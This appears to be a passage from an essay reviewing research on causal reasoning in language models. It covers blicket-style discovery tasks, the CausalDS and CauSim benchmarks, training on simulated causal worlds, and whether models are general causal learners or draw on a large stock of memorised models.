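Rules that need two objects take more work to discover. Testing each of the four objects alone identifies the nexioms if either one is enough to start the machine. If both are needed, a learner can then test each group of three, for a total of eight tests. The nexioms are the two objects whose absence keeps the machine from starting. Adults who got everything right took about 11 tests on average, and GPT-5 took about 10.

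Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers. But the researchers had selected those people for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult with both rules, and all the models tested are now at least a generation old. The bias towards single causes is therefore no longer a general feature of language models, though most of the weaker models in this study showed it strongly.

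Adults' bias also depends on how they get their evidence. When both nexioms were needed, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. In a third group, adults proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% identified the right objects.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 can plan experiments and learn from them, but weaker evidence that it can do so in an unfamiliar setting. Its training data probably included text about blickets, and calling them nexioms hardly disguises the task.

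### Hidden causal systems told as stories

Real data contain confounders and chance variation, which the games leave out. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) builds tests around hidden causal systems. A program draws a causal graph, gives it rules and generates a table of data, and a language model writes a story to match. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation washes soil away. An unmeasured variable, how easily water passes through the subsoil, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose.

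An AI agent gets the story and the table, and can write programs to analyse the data. It might have to estimate the average amount of soil that irrigation washes away, or recognize that the data can't settle this. The subsidy affects the soil only through irrigation, so it can help deal with the hidden confounder, but it determines the average effect only with a further assumption, such as that irrigation does the same harm on every field. Among the twelve agents tested, the most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be worked out when it couldn't, usually on the basis of a variable like the subsidy.

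All twelve models could reconstruct the causal graph, but the story more or less states it, so this mainly tests reading. The models differed much more in judging what can be inferred from the graph. On the harder, 200-task exam, GPT-6 Astra got 90.4% of the right-or-wrong decisions correct, Claude Fable 5.1 got 85.4%, and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B got 47.4%. Some models answered nearly every answerable question but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

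The exams also replace some variables with several noisy measurements. Agents had to give a range that would contain the true effect 95% of the time, and all of them gave ranges that missed it too often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred near the right value but too narrow. Astra made the best decisions on both exams but came fourth overall on the harder one because its ranges missed the true effect too often.

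When Leban and colleagues changed only the story and the names of the variables, the results stayed stable. The agents therefore weren't relying on particular causes they had read about, which counts against the strong claim for machines. But they were using a graph that someone had described to them, and they couldn't intervene. Other new tests let agents intervene. CausaLab gives them a limited number of interventions in an invented laboratory. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts hidden confounders, biased samples and measurement errors into interactive games, which makes them more like ordinary science than the ARC-AGI-3 games are.

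### Training on simulated causal worlds

If machines need practice at causal reasoning, developers can invent causal systems for them to practise on. Developers already do this for networks that estimate effects from tables of data. Two studies from 2026 tried it with language models, and their findings seem to conflict on how far the practice carries over.

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, created artificial worlds with known causal arrows and on-off rules. The researchers trained language models on sentences describing events in these worlds, then asked the models about observations and interventions. The models learned single mechanisms, and they coped with changes in how often events occurred if they had seen some examples of such changes in training. But they struggled to combine mechanisms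 into new chains, handle new structures and use what they had learned on related tasks. For instance, a model might learn that a lamp sets off a bell and that the bell makes a dog bark, but not that lighting the lamp would make the dog bark.

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, report much better transfer. They had language models write causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time so that the systems could grow large without breaking. They tested this method with GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. Running such a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual, so the researchers could reward a model in training for right answers. To stop it from guessing, they usually asked for the value of every variable. The variables had meaningless four-letter names.

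After this training, models reasoned better about medical systems they hadn't seen and about systems described in ordinary language, and they scored higher on other researchers' tests. They also did better than larger models from the same family that hadn't had this training.

The two studies tested different abilities. In *CauSim*, the question included the complete causal system, so the model practised working out consequences, a procedure that doesn't depend on what the variables are called. In the ICLR study, the model had to learn the mechanisms during training and recall them later. Facts about one invented world are no use in another, which is premise 4 applied to machines instead of people, but a method for using a causal model can be. Neither study tested whether a model could discover an unknown system by acting on it.

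### General learning or a very large stock of models

The best AI models may succeed because they have become general causal learners, which can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. Or they may have learned so many causal models, from text and from training, that almost nothing people test them on is new to them. In the second case, they could fail as soon as they were tested on something new.

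There are good reasons to take the large stock seriously. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier sets of puzzles. Those puzzles use a number for each colour, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right numbers in its reasoning without being told them. Developers may have prepared for the new games too. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, far above any earlier model, and Anthropic hadn't explained the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* names specially prepared data and training by reward as plausible factors. This is only a guess, though nobody outside the companies can rule it out.

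Knowledge of complete games can't explain the results by itself, though. GPT-5.5 already knew Tetris, Pong and many other games, and this knowledge misled it. The private games also differ from one another, from existing video games and from the public examples. A model that had memorized similar games would still need to notice which rules had changed, and GPT-6 Astra did this in fewer moves than most people who succeeded.

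Some evidence from inside language models also suggests that they separate the form of a situation from its content. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied eleven models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones could work out unstated relationships, such as who is whose grandmother, equally well when the people had invented names. In one experiment, a model read that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. The researchers replaced its internal record of Beth with that of Eve, whom another text had described as Daisy's daughter. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had evidently stored the family's structure separately from the names. However, these relationships came from a text, and the model did not have to discover any causes.

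The two explanations overlap. People also combine stored knowledge in new ways, as in the balloon and porcupine example. If a machine has stored small reusable parts, such as "this needs two causes" or "that blocks the way", and can assemble them into a model of almost anything, it is a general-purpose causal reasoner in the relevant sense. The disagreement is over whether it can build models that don't resemble anything in its training.

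An experimenter could test this with pairs of games that have the same causal graph and equally complicated rules. In one game of each pair, things would behave in familiar ways, so that a key opens a door. In the other, the rules would be very strange, so that moving a red object away from a blue one might change the colour of whatever the player touched three moves earlier. Suppose an ideal learner needs 20 moves in either game. A general learner might take 25 in both, while a machine that relied on a stock of familiar models might take 25 in the first and 200 in the second.

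People would probably find the strange games harder too, because they expect objects to behave in certain ways. The experimenter should therefore compare how much the strangeness slows people and machines down. Somebody outside the AI companies would have to write the games' rules after the models finished training, and keep them secret.

Some of the games should also include chance and hidden causes. For example, a hidden clock could switch on a lamp and, two moves later, open a door, so the lamp would seem to open the door. The experimenter could then announce a change to one rule and ask the player to predict the results before making another move. A player with a correct causal model would change only the predictions that depend on that rule.
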